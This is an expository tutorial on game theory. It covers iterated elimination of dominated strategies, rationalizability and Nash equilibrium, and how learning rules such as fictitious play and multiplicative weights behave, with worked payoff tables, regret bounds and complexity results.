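# Iterated elimination of dominated strategies and Nash equilibrium as predictions of how learning agents play

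## What is a normal-form game, and what does it mean for an agent to learn one?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. It has two basic ways of predicting what the decision-makers will do. The first, iterated elimination of dominated strategies, repeatedly removes every option that does worse than some other option no matter what the opponents do, and predicts that players will choose only from the options that remain. The second predicts a Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own.

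Textbooks usually explain iterated elimination of dominated strategies and Nash equilibrium by picturing players who think the game through before they move. But many players now use algorithms to make decisions, including sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads, as Hartline (2026) points out in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. A learning algorithm tries an action, sees what it earns and adjusts. Whether such agents end up playing as either concept predicts depends on the game, the learning rule, and what counts as matching the prediction.

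### Players, strategies and payoffs

A normal-form game consists of a list of players, the strategies available to each, and a numerical payoff for each player for every combination of strategies. All players choose at once, without seeing what the others choose. A two-player game fits in a table. The Prisoner's Dilemma is usually told as a story about two suspects in separate cells, who can each cooperate by keeping silent or defect by informing on the other. Here is the game with the payoffs given in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026).

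| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

One player, Row, picks a row, and the other, Column, picks a column. The first number in the cell they select is Row's payoff and the second is Column's. If Row cooperates and Column defects, the result is the top right cell, where Row gets 0 and Column gets 5. If both defect, each gets 1, less than the 3 each would get if both cooperated.

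Cooperating and defecting are pure strategies. A player can also randomize, and a probability distribution over pure strategies is a mixed strategy. Payoffs then become averages. Write $p_j(s_j)$ for the probability that player $j$ plays the pure strategy $s_j$, and $u_i(s)$ for player $i$'s payoff at the combination $s$. The expected payoff is

$$u_i(p) = \sum_{s} \Big( \prod_{j} p_j(s_j) \Big)\, u_i(s).$$

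Suppose Row cooperates with probability 0.5 and Column with probability 0.25. Both cooperate with probability 0.125, only Row with 0.375, only Column with 0.125, and neither with 0.375. Row's expected payoff is 0.125 × 3 + 0.375 × 0 + 0.125 × 5 + 0.375 × 1 = 1.375. Column's expected payoff, calculated with the same probabilities, is 2.625. We can multiply the players' probabilities only because they randomize independently, without a shared signal.

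A player who must choose before seeing the others' choices needs a belief, which is a probability distribution over what the others will play. A best response to that belief is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against it. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin. Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match, and Column wins 1 from Row if they differ. If Row believes that Column will show Heads with probability 0.7, Heads earns Row 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average and Tails earns −0.4, so Heads is the best response. Mixing the two would earn less than 0.4, because it averages the two payoffs. In every finite game, a mixed strategy's expected payoff is likewise an average of pure-strategy payoffs, so at least one pure strategy is always a best response.

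### Dominance and solution concepts

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row doesn't need a belief about what Column will do, because defecting gives Row a payoff of 5 instead of 3 if Column cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if Column defects. One strategy strictly dominates another when it gives a higher payoff against every combination of the opponents' strategies, as defecting does here. A strictly dominated strategy is never a best response, because the strategy that dominates it has a higher payoff in every case and therefore a higher average payoff, whatever probabilities a belief puts on the opponents' choices.

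The dominating strategy may be a mixed one, and this is easy to miss. Garrido-Merchán gives Row three strategies with these payoffs:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

Neither A nor B dominates C, since each does worse than C in one of the columns. But a player who tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B has an expected payoff of 2 in every column, which is more than the 1 from C. A program that compares strategies only in pairs will therefore keep C, while one that also searches over mixtures will eliminate it. Linear programming makes that search easy.

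A strategy weakly dominates another if its payoff is never lower and is sometimes higher. In a small example of Hartline's, Up gives Row a payoff of 1 against Left and 0 against Right, while Down gives 0 against both, so Up weakly dominates Down. The dominance isn't strict because the two strategies tie against Right. Unlike a strictly dominated strategy, Down can therefore be a best response, but only if Row is certain that Column will play Right.

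A solution concept is a rule that assigns to each game the outcomes that count as its solution. People use such rules to predict what players will do, to advise a player, and to judge whether an algorithm has finished. According to Garrido-Merchán, game theorists treat a solution concept as a prediction, in the sense of a set of outcomes consistent with an account of rational agents, without claiming that anyone will reach them. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, treat it as a target for their algorithms to reach.

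Iterated elimination rules out strategies but doesn't predict which of the remaining ones players will choose, while a Nash equilibrium specifies every player's strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both predict mutual defection. In matching pennies, elimination removes nothing, because each side of the coin is a best response to some belief about the other player's choice, but the only Nash equilibrium has both players showing Heads with probability one half.

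### Learning by repetition

An agent can learn a game by playing it with the same players for $T$ rounds. If the opponents never changed their behaviour, this would be an ordinary problem of trial and error. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this by fixing one player's action in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting is better for Row in both cases, since it earns 5 instead of 3 when Column always cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 when Column always defects.

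In the stag hunt, by contrast, the better choice depends on what the other player does. Two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. A hare is worth 3 to whoever hunts it, while the stag is worth 4 to each hunter if both hunt it but only 1 to a hunter who tries alone. If the other hunter is learning too, experience from a hundred rounds ago may be a poor guide to which choice is better now.

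An agent's learning also depends on how much it sees after each round. With full feedback, it sees what each of its strategies would have earned against the opponents' actual choices. With bandit feedback (named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits"), it sees only the payoff of the strategy it played. A pricing program has bandit feedback if it knows its own sales at today's price but has to guess what another price would have brought in.

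An agent with bandit feedback can still learn because it can estimate the payoffs it didn't see. In the standard method, which Hartline describes, the agent divides the payoff it received by the probability with which it chose that strategy, and records zero for every other strategy. For example, an agent that plays Heads with probability 1/5 and earns 1 from it records 5 for Heads. It records 0 for Heads the other four-fifths of the time, so the average is 1, which is correct. Individual estimates vary widely, though, especially for strategies the agent rarely plays, so it must keep trying every strategy occasionally.

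A learning rule can also be restricted in what it uses about the other players. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments may depend on that player's own payoffs and on what everyone plays, but not on the others' payoffs. They adopt this restriction because it is much easier to observe what others do than why they do it. As an example of what it excludes, they give a rule that computes a game's equilibrium from everyone's payoffs and moves each player steadily towards it. This rule always reaches the equilibrium, but a player would need to know the whole payoff table to follow it. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) reserves the term "completely uncoupled" for rules that use only the player's own past strategies and the payoffs they brought, which is all the information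 an agent with bandit feedback has.

### Two rules at work on matching pennies

Fictitious play is the oldest of the learning rules that matter here. The mathematician George Brown introduced it around 1950 as a way of solving games by calculation. Each player counts how often the opponent has used each strategy, treats the frequencies as a belief, and plays a best response to it. In the version that Ozdaglar (2005), in *Learning in Games*, teaches, players begin with some invented counts, so that they have a belief before anything has happened. If $c(s)$ is the invented count for the opponent's strategy $s$ and $N_{t-1}(s)$ the number of times the opponent has really played it before round $t$, the belief in round $t$ is

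$$b_t(s) = \frac{c(s) + N_{t-1}(s)}{\sum_{s'} \left[ c(s') + N_{t-1}(s') \right]}.$$

Let both players of matching pennies start with a count of 1 for Heads and 0.5 for Tails. (The half avoids ties.) Each then expects Heads with probability 1/1.5, or 0.67. Row, who wants to match, shows Heads; Column, who wants to differ, shows Tails, and wins. Row adds one to its count for Tails, Column adds one to its count for Heads, and so on:

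| Round | Row's belief that Column shows Heads | Column's belief that Row shows Heads | Row shows | Column shows | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Heads | Tails | Column |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | Tails | Tails | Row |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.57 | Tails | Tails | Row |

After the third round, Column's counts for Row are 2 Heads and 2.5 Tails. Column now expects Tails and switches to Heads, and Row will keep losing until its own counts for Column favor Heads.

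The rule is uncoupled, since neither player ever looks at the other's payoffs. Ozdaglar notes that each player wrongly assumes the opponent draws from one fixed mixed strategy, when the opponent is learning too. Each new observation counts for less than the one before, because it joins a longer record. Berger (2005) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown had the players update in turn, with the second taking account of the first one's latest move. Nearly all later authors have them update simultaneously, as in the table above.

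Multiplicative weights (also known as exponential weights, or Hedge) reacts more gently. The agent always plays a mixed strategy and after each round raises the probability of whatever would have done well. If $o_t$ is what the opponent played in round $t$, the update, in the exponential form that *Last Round Convergence and No-Instant Regret in Repeated Games with Asymmetric Information* (2020) takes from Freund and Schapire, is

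$$p_{t+1}(s) = \frac{p_t(s)\, e^{\eta\, u(s,\, o_t)}}{\sum_{s'} p_t(s')\, e^{\eta\, u(s',\, o_t)}}.$$

(That paper uses losses, so its exponent has a minus sign.) The learning rate is $\eta$. We set it to $\ln 2$, about 0.69, to keep the arithmetic easy. Each update then doubles the weight of a side of the coin that would have won and halves the weight of one that would have lost. Dividing by the total turns the weights back into probabilities. Both players start at one half, and we assume that chance gives the same coins as before.

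| Round | Row's probability of Heads | Column's probability of Heads | Row shows | Column shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Heads | Tails |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Tails | Tails |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.50 | Tails | Tails |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.80 | | |

Column plays Tails in round 1, so Heads would have lost for Row and Tails would have won. Row's weights on Heads and Tails therefore go from 1 and 1 to 0.5 and 2, which makes the probability of Heads 0.5/2.5 = 0.20. By round 4, Row plays Tails with probability close to 1, and Column plays Heads with high probability. Nobody would choose such a high learning rate in practice. For 10,000 rounds with two strategies, the rate Hartline recommends is below 0.01, and a single round would then raise a probability of 0.50 to at most 0.51.

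### Regret

Winning is a poor measure of how well an agent has learned, because it depends on the opponent. Regret compares the agent with what it could have done against the same opposing moves. External regret is the gap between what the agent earned and what its best single strategy would have earned in every round:

$$R_i^{\text{ext}}(T) = \max_{s'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u_i(s', s_{-i}^t) - u_i(s^t) \right],$$

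where $s^t$ is the combination played in round $t$ and $s_{-i}^t$ the part of it that the others played. In the three rounds above Row lost once and won twice, for a total of 1. Tails throughout would have earned 3, so Row's external regret is 2.

Swap regret allows a subtler kind of hindsight. The comparison is now with an agent that replaces each strategy, wherever it was played, with another, according to a rule $\phi$:

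$$R_i^{\text{swap}}(T) = \max_{\phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u_i(\phi(s_i^t), s_{-i}^t) - u_i(s^t) \right].$$

External regret is the special case of swap regret in which the rule $\phi$ replaces every strategy with the same one, so swap regret is always at least as large. It can be much larger. Garrido-Merchán considers two players of rock-paper-scissors who always make the same move as each other, with each move coming up a third of the time. Every round is a draw. If one player had always shown Paper instead, it would have beaten Rock, lost to Scissors and drawn with Paper, for an average gain of zero. The same is true of Rock and Scissors, so external regret is zero. But if the player had shown Paper whenever it was about to show Rock, it would have gained a third of a point per round on average. If it had also replaced Paper with Scissors and Scissors with Rock, it would have won every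 round.

An agent has "no regret" if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the opponents do. Fictitious play does not meet this condition. The history of play determines its next move, so an opponent who knows the rule can win every round of matching pennies. Always showing the better of the two sides would have at least broken even, so the agent's regret stays at 1 per round or more. Hartline gives a general theorem that no learning rule without randomness can guarantee vanishing regret per round.

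Multiplicative weights is a no-regret learning rule. With $k$ strategies, payoffs between 0 and $h$, full feedback and a well-chosen learning rate, its expected external regret per round over $T$ rounds is at most $2h\sqrt{\ln k / T}$. For 100 strategies, payoffs between 0 and 1 and 10,000 rounds, that bound is 0.043. Under bandit feedback, the best bound Hartline quotes for a variant of the rule is $2.63\,h\sqrt{k \ln k / T}$, which is 0.56 for the same numbers, a very weak guarantee when payoffs are at most 1. Lowering this bound to 0.043 would take about 1.7 million rounds.

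### Average play and current play

Learning a game can refer to the players' average play or their current play. Average play is how often they have used each combination of strategies over all rounds so far. Current play is the strategies, possibly mixed, that they use in the present round. Regret concerns only average play. As *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) observes, a player's total payoff and both kinds of regret depend on how often each combination occurred, not on the order of the rounds.

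A record of play has to show how often each combination of actions occurs, not only how often each player chooses each action. If two players of matching pennies both alternate between Heads and Tails and always choose the same side, each plays Heads half the time, as in the equilibrium, but Row wins every round.

Average play can settle down even when current play never does. In matching pennies, a fictitious player picks one side of the coin each round, ties aside, so only its average can approach one half. An agent using multiplicative weights could in principle keep its probabilities at one half, but in the simulations in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020), two such agents that observed each other's exact probabilities cycled, and agents that saw only the coins played did not settle either. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates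 in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that when one player's gain is the other's loss, players using multiplicative weights spend most of their time near pure strategies, with almost all the probability on one action.

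## How does iterated elimination of dominated strategies work?

Iterated elimination deletes the strictly dominated strategies from a game, then deletes any that are strictly dominated in the smaller game that remains, and so on until no remaining strategy is strictly dominated. The deletion is repeated because removing one player's strategy may make one of the other player's strategies become dominated.

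Let $S_i^0$ be the set of all of player $i$'s pure strategies, $S_i^k$ the set left after $k$ rounds, and $S_{-i}^k$ the set of combinations that the other players can still choose. The next set is

$$S_i^{k+1} = \{\, s_i \in S_i^k : \text{no mixture } m \text{ over } S_i^k \text{ has } u_i(m, s_{-i}) > u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \text{ for all } s_{-i} \in S_{-i}^k \,\}.$$

In this version, every player deletes all of their dominated strategies in each round. *Iterated Dominance and Rationalizability* (Battigalli, 2026) calls this maximal iterated dominance. In a finite game, a player never runs out of strategies, because a best response to any belief about the opponents' remaining strategies survives. The procedure also has to end, because each round removes at least one strategy and each player keeps at least one. If two players have ten strategies each, it takes at most 18 rounds.

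### Two worked examples

In this game, Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| M | 0, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |

No pure strategy dominates another, so comparing strategies only in pairs would delete nothing. For Row, T is better than B against L and R but worse against C, and M is better than B against C and R but worse against L. For Column, L is the best choice if Row plays T or M but the worst if Row plays B.

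Suppose instead that Row tosses a fair coin to choose between T and M. The expected payoff is 1.5 against L, 1.5 against C and 2 against R, while B pays 1 every time. So the mixture strictly dominates B. (Any mixture that plays T with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, and M otherwise, would also do.)

Once B is gone, Column gets a payoff of 2 from L, 1 from C and 0 from R in both remaining rows, so L strictly dominates C and R. Against L, Row gets 3 from T and 0 from M, so M is eliminated too. Only T and L are left, with payoffs of 3 for Row and 2 for Column. A game is dominance-solvable if elimination leaves each player a single strategy, as it does here.

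Battigalli's example has two firms that make the same product and choose how much to produce. The price is 7 minus their total output, but never below zero, and each unit costs 1 to make. Each firm can produce 0, 2, 3 or 4 units, or slightly less than 1. If that last amount is 0.9, a firm's profits are as follows.

| Own output | Rival makes 0 | Rival makes 0.9 | Rival makes 2 | Rival makes 3 | Rival makes 4 |
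|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4.59 | 3.78 | 2.79 | 1.89 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 6.3 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | 8 | 4.4 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

Making 0.9 is always more profitable than making nothing, and making 3 is always more profitable than making 4, so both firms drop 0 and 4. Making 0.9 is more profitable than making 2 when the rival makes 4, but with 4 gone, 2 dominates 0.9, so both firms drop 0.9. Making 3 is more profitable than making 2 only when the rival makes 0 or 0.9, so once those outputs are gone, both firms drop 3 as well. Only 2 is left, and each firm earns a profit of 4.

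Both games take three rounds. Wu, Xu and Yao (2022), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, define a game's elimination length as the smallest number of rounds it needs. Matching pennies has length zero. The length matters for agents that have to learn the game by playing it. Wu and colleagues also cite a result that in two-player games with random payoffs, if one player's number of strategies grows more slowly than the logarithm of the other's, the share of strategies that survive elimination tends to zero as the games get larger.

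### Testing for a mixed dominator

It was easy to guess the coin toss between T and M, but a computer needs a systematic test. Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance*, give one that uses linear programming, a standard method for minimizing or maximizing a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Suppose we want to know whether a mixture strictly dominates Row's strategy $s^*$. First add a constant to all of Row's payoffs to make them positive, which doesn't change any comparison between strategies. Then give each of Row's other strategies $s$ a weight $p_s \ge 0$, and solve

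$$\text{minimize } \sum_{s} p_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s} p_s\, u(s, c) \;\ge\; u(s^*, c) \ \text{ for every column } c.$$

The weights don't have to add up to 1. A mixture strictly dominates $s^*$ exactly when the minimum total is below 1. If such a mixture exists, its payoff is higher than that of $s^*$ in every column, so we can shrink its weights slightly and still satisfy the constraints, which brings the total below 1. Conversely, if the total is below 1, we can add the missing probability to any strategy. Because all payoffs are positive, this raises the left-hand side in every column and gives a mixture that strictly dominates $s^*$.

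To test B in the first example, add 1 to Row's payoffs. T now pays 4, 1 and 3 in the three columns, M pays 1, 4 and 3, and B pays 2 in each. The constraints are

$$4p_T + p_M \ge 2, \qquad p_T + 4p_M \ge 2, \qquad 3p_T + 3p_M \ge 2.$$

Adding the constraints for L and C gives $5(p_T + p_M) \ge 4$, so the total weight is at least 0.8, and weights of 0.4 and 0.4 achieve it. The minimum total is below 1, so B is strictly dominated. Giving the remaining 0.2 to T produces a mixture of 0.6 T and 0.4 M, which earns 1.8, 1.2 and 2 in the original game.

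The test for weak dominance is similar. The weights must add up to 1, and the mixture must do at least as well as $s^*$ in every column. Under these constraints, the program maximizes the mixture's advantage over $s^*$, summed over all columns. Some mixture weakly dominates $s^*$ exactly when the maximum is above zero.

### Dominated strategies are those that no belief supports

A strictly dominated strategy is never a best response. Less obviously, every strategy that isn't strictly dominated is a best response to some belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* gives both facts as one lemma, often known as Pearce's lemma.

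We can see the converse by plotting the payoffs in Garrido-Merchán's game, where Row's three strategies pay (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1) against Left and Right. Row's mixed strategies fill the triangle between these points. The coin toss between the first two strategies strictly dominates the third, so its point, (2, 2), lies above and to the right of (1, 1). If we raise the third strategy's payoffs to (3, 3), no point of the new triangle is better in both columns, and we can draw a straight line through (3, 3) with the whole triangle on one side of it. The slope of that line gives us a belief. Here we can use a slope of −1, which corresponds to believing that Left and Right are equally likely. Under that belief, the third strategy earns 3 and the others earn 2.

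The general proof uses the same idea in more dimensions. List the opponents' possible combinations as $1, \dots, n$, and let $v(s)$ be the vector of payoffs that strategy $s$ earns against them. Let $V$ be the set of payoff vectors of all the player's mixed strategies, and $Q$ the set of vectors larger than $v(s^*)$ in every coordinate. If no mixture strictly dominates $s^*$, then $V$ and $Q$ have no point in common. Both sets are convex, meaning that they contain the whole line segment between any two of their points. The separating hyperplane theorem then provides a nonzero vector $w$ and a number $c$ such that

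$$w \cdot y \le c \ \text{ for all } y \in V, \qquad w \cdot x \ge c \ \text{ for all } x \in Q.$$

No coordinate of $w$ is negative, since otherwise we could push $w \cdot x$ below $c$ by making the matching coordinate of $x$ large enough. So we can divide $w$ and $c$ by the sum of $w$'s coordinates, which makes $w$ a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the opponents' combinations. Points of $Q$ come arbitrarily close to $v(s^*)$, so $w \cdot v(s^*) \ge c$. Every other strategy's expected payoff under $w$ is at most $c$, so $s^*$ is a best response to $w$.

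This way of proving the result goes back to Bernheim, according to *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory* (2024), while Pearce used the minimax theorem for zero-sum games. In Pearce's approach, the player picks a mixture to replace $s^*$, and an adversary picks the opponents' strategies to minimize the player's gain from the replacement. By the minimax theorem, either some mixture guarantees a positive gain and so strictly dominates $s^*$, or the adversary has a mixed strategy against which no replacement gains anything. That mixed strategy is a belief to which $s^*$ is a best response.

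### Rationalizability

In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, Bernheim (1984) assumed only that players are rational and know this about each other, and concluded that they will choose rationalizable strategies. Pearce (1984) reached the same conclusion in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief that assigns positive probability only to the other players' rationalizable strategies.

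This means that a player can defend the choice with a chain of beliefs in which every expected action can also be defended. In matching pennies, Row can defend Heads by expecting Column to show Heads. Column might show Heads if Column expects Row to show Tails. Row might show Tails if Row expects Column to show Tails, and Column might do that if Column expects Row to show Heads. The chain is now back where it started, and all four choices are justified. Bernheim uses a similar cycle to show that strategies can be rationalizable without being part of a Nash equilibrium.

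In the three-by-three game, some chains fail because Row has no reason to play B. Whatever Row believes, the expected payoffs from T and M average at least 1.5, so at least one of them is better than B's payoff of 1. Now suppose Column thinks Row will play B with probability $b$. Column then expects $2 - 2b$ from L, $1 + b$ from C and $3b$ from R, so choosing C or R makes sense only if $b$ is at least 1/3. A Column player who is sure that Row is rational must therefore play L.

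In a finite two-player game, the strategies that survive elimination are exactly the rationalizable ones. By Pearce's lemma, deleting the strictly dominated strategies in a round means deleting those that aren't best responses to any belief about what is left. A rationalizable strategy has to be as good as every strategy in the original game, while elimination compares it only with those that remain. Battigalli explains that this doesn't change the result, because a strategy that has already been deleted can't be a best response to a belief about the survivors.

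### Three or more players

With three players, the answer depends on what kinds of belief we allow. In an example from a Columbia University problem set, player 1 chooses U or D, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses one of four options. The table shows player 3's payoffs. The problem set leaves a number in these payoffs unspecified, and we set it to 6. We assume that players 1 and 2 each get the same payoff whatever happens, so none of their strategies is dominated.

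| Player 3's choice | U and L | U and R | D and L | D and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Option 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Option 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Option 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If player 3 believes that the others will play U and L with probability one half, and D and R otherwise, option 2 earns 6, options 1 and 3 earn 5, and option 4 earns 4. Option 2 is a best response to this belief, so no mixture strictly dominates it.

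The belief is correlated, however, because learning that player 1 chose U would tell player 3 that player 2 chose L. Suppose instead that player 3 must treat the two choices as independent, with probability $p$ for U and $q$ for L. Then U and L together have probability $a = pq$, and D and R together have probability $b = (1-p)(1-q)$. For option 2 to do at least as well as option 4, $6(a + b)$ must be at least 4, so $a + b$ must be at least 2/3. For it to do at least as well as options 1 and 3, $a$ and $b$ must each be at most 60% of their sum. Each must then be at least 40% of that sum, and therefore at least 4/15, so their product must be at least 16/225, about 0.071. But $ab = p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$, which is never more than 1/16, or 0.0625, so no independent belief makes option 2 a best response.

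Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) point out in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* that Pearce's lemma fails for independent beliefs because the set of such beliefs isn't convex. Being certain that the opponents will play U and L is an independent belief, as is being certain of D and R, but an even mixture of the two is correlated. Bernheim required independence, so with three or more players his rationalizable set can be smaller than the set that survives elimination. If we allow correlated beliefs, the two sets are the same for any number of players.

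Bernheim argued that correlated beliefs make no sense when players choose separately, since one player's choice can't affect another's. Hillas and Kohlberg reply that a player's beliefs can be correlated even if the choices are independent. For example, players 1 and 2 might be strangers in a stag hunt, and player 3 might not know whether people in this situation tend to play it safe. If player 3 learned that one of them had chosen the hare, it would be reasonable to think it more likely that the other had too. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, consider independence appropriate for a laboratory, where players sit in separate rooms and the game includes any signals they share, and correlation appropriate when players may be responding to common signals that the model leaves out. Hillas and Kohlberg's argument seems the stronger one because it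 applies even in the laboratory, where separate rooms keep the players from coordinating but don't remove player 3's uncertainty about how people usually play.

### Why order doesn't matter for strict dominance

So far, players have deleted every dominated strategy in each round. They could instead delete one at a time, in any order, and in a finite game they would end up with the same strategies. The proof has two steps.

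The first step is to show that a strictly dominated strategy stays strictly dominated until it is deleted. Let $G$ be the current game, and $G'$ the game after some of its strictly dominated strategies are deleted. Suppose $s$ was strictly dominated in $G$ and is still present in $G'$. Take any belief about the opponents' strategies in $G'$, and let $t$ be a best response to it among the player's strategies in $G$. Then $t$ earns more than $s$ under this belief, because a strictly dominated strategy is never a best response. For the same reason, $t$ wasn't strictly dominated in $G$, so it is still available in $G'$, and $s$ is not a best response there. This is true of every such belief, so by Pearce's lemma $s$ is strictly dominated in $G'$.

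The second step is an induction on the number of strategies. If $G$ has no strictly dominated strategies, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, assume order doesn't matter in any game with fewer strategies than $G$, and let $G^*$ be the game we get from $G$ by deleting all its strictly dominated strategies at once. Suppose we begin by deleting only some of them, which leaves $G'$. By the first step, the others are still strictly dominated in $G'$, so deleting them next leads to $G^*$. Since $G'$ has fewer strategies than $G$, every way of continuing from it ends in the same game, including those that go through $G^*$. So whatever we delete first, we end with the same game we would reach from $G^*$.

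Apt's *Direct Proofs of Order Independence* (2010) gives essentially this proof for a whole family of dominance relations, using a 1942 result by the mathematician Max Newman in place of the induction. The proof works for any number of players, so Bernheim's claim in a footnote that order matters with more than two players is wrong for strict dominance in finite games.

### Why it does matter for weak dominance

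Order can change the result if players also delete weakly dominated strategies. Consider this game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| M | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| B | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

M weakly dominates both T and B. If Row deletes T first, M and B remain. L and R give Column the same payoff against M, but R gives Column 1 against B and L gives 0. Column therefore deletes L, and Row gets 2 and Column gets 1 whether Row plays M or B. If Row deletes B first, T and M remain. L is now better for Column, because it gives 1 against T and R gives 0. Column deletes R, and both players get 1. If Row deletes T and B together, Column is indifferent between L and R and keeps both, so either outcome is possible.

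The first step of the proof fails because M is better than T only against R. Once R is gone, the two do equally well and T is no longer dominated.

One response is to fix the order with a rule, such as requiring everyone to delete all their weakly dominated strategies in every round. Hillas and Kohlberg object that any such rule rests on a hidden assumption that players consider strategies deleted late to be infinitely more likely than those deleted early. In the game above, deleting T first makes sense if Column thinks Row is far more likely to choose B than T by mistake, but nothing in the payoffs supports that. They find weak dominance well motivated only when a single round of deleting weakly dominated strategies is followed by as many rounds of strict deletion as possible. Here that leaves M and both columns.

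In some games the order of elimination makes no real difference even for weak dominance. Apt's *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures* describes a sufficient condition due to Marx and Swinkels. If a player can switch between two strategies without changing their own payoff, given the others' choices, the switch must not change anyone else's payoff either. The games left by different orders can then differ only in the names of strategies and in duplicates that give everyone identical payoffs. The game above violates the condition in row M, where Column gets 1 either way but Row gets 1 or 2. Every two-player zero-sum game satisfies it, because one player's payoff determines the other's.

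### How hard elimination is to compute

Strict elimination is fast. A computer runs the linear program for each strategy, deletes the strictly dominated ones, and repeats until there are none left to delete. Each linear program takes polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the payoff table, and every pass except the last deletes at least one strategy. The computer needs to try only one order of deletion, because the order doesn't affect the result.

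If only pure strategies count as dominators, there is a simpler method. Knuth, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1988), in *A Note on Strategy Elimination in Bimatrix Games*, showed how to complete the elimination in time proportional to the cube of the number of strategies, while the straightforward approach takes time proportional to the fourth power. For two players with 100 strategies each, that means about 8 million steps rather than 1.6 billion, ignoring constant factors. As Conitzer and Sandholm describe it, the method keeps a count for each ordered pair of a player's strategies, recording how many opposing strategies prevent the first from dominating the second. Each deletion lowers some of these counts, and when a count reaches zero, the second strategy in that pair can be deleted. Using many processors at once is unlikely to help much, because Knuth and colleagues proved that the problem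 is P-complete, which suggests that the steps have to be done in sequence. *The Complexity of Iterated Strategy Elimination* (Pauly, 2009) showed that the problem is P-complete even when the table contains only three different payoffs.

With weak dominance, following any one order to the end is still fast, but deciding whether some order would delete a particular strategy is NP-complete. This means that no known method solves the problem in polynomial time, and that such a method would also make it possible to solve thousands of other problems that people consider intractable. Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel (1993) found this contrast between strict and weak dominance in *The Complexity of Eliminating Dominated Strategies*. Conitzer and Sandholm later showed that the weak version remains NP-complete with only two players and payoffs of 0 and 1, whether or not mixtures count as dominators. Deciding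 whether some order leaves each player a single strategy is also NP-complete in these cases.

Their proof translates logic puzzles into games. Solving a puzzle means making each variable true or false so that every condition, such as "x is true or y is false", holds. The game has a pair of strategies for each variable, and any order of elimination can delete at most one of them. Which one is deleted determines whether the variable is true or false. The target strategy can be deleted only if, for each condition, the players have already deleted a strategy whose deletion satisfies it. Anyone who could quickly find the right order could therefore quickly solve the puzzle.

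Pauly proves that the weak version takes only polynomial time in zero-sum games, and also when players must delete all their weakly dominated strategies at once. Strict elimination becomes harder if only mixtures of a few pure strategies can count as dominators. A programmer might impose this limit to save computation, but Conitzer and Sandholm show that the order of elimination then matters, and that with a limit of three, deciding whether a given strategy can be eliminated is NP-complete. This happens because when a strategy in a mixture is eliminated, we may have to replace it with the mixture that dominates it, which can take the total over the limit.

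All these running times are relative to the size of the payoff table, which can be enormous. In poker, a strategy specifies what to do with every hand after every sequence of bets, so the table grows exponentially with the size of the game tree. Ganzfried (2025), in *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games*, gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds dominated actions directly in the tree, without building the table.

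### Infinite games

With infinitely many strategies, elimination may never start. Bernheim describes a game, suggested by Mark Machina, in which two players each name a positive integer and the lower number wins. If there were a maximum of 100, naming 100 could never win, and naming 1 would be strictly better. After both players deleted 100, the same would be true of 99, and so on until only 1 remained. Without a maximum, there is no highest number to delete first. Every number is a best response to an opponent who names the next one up, as 1,000 is to 1,001, so every positive integer is rationalizable.

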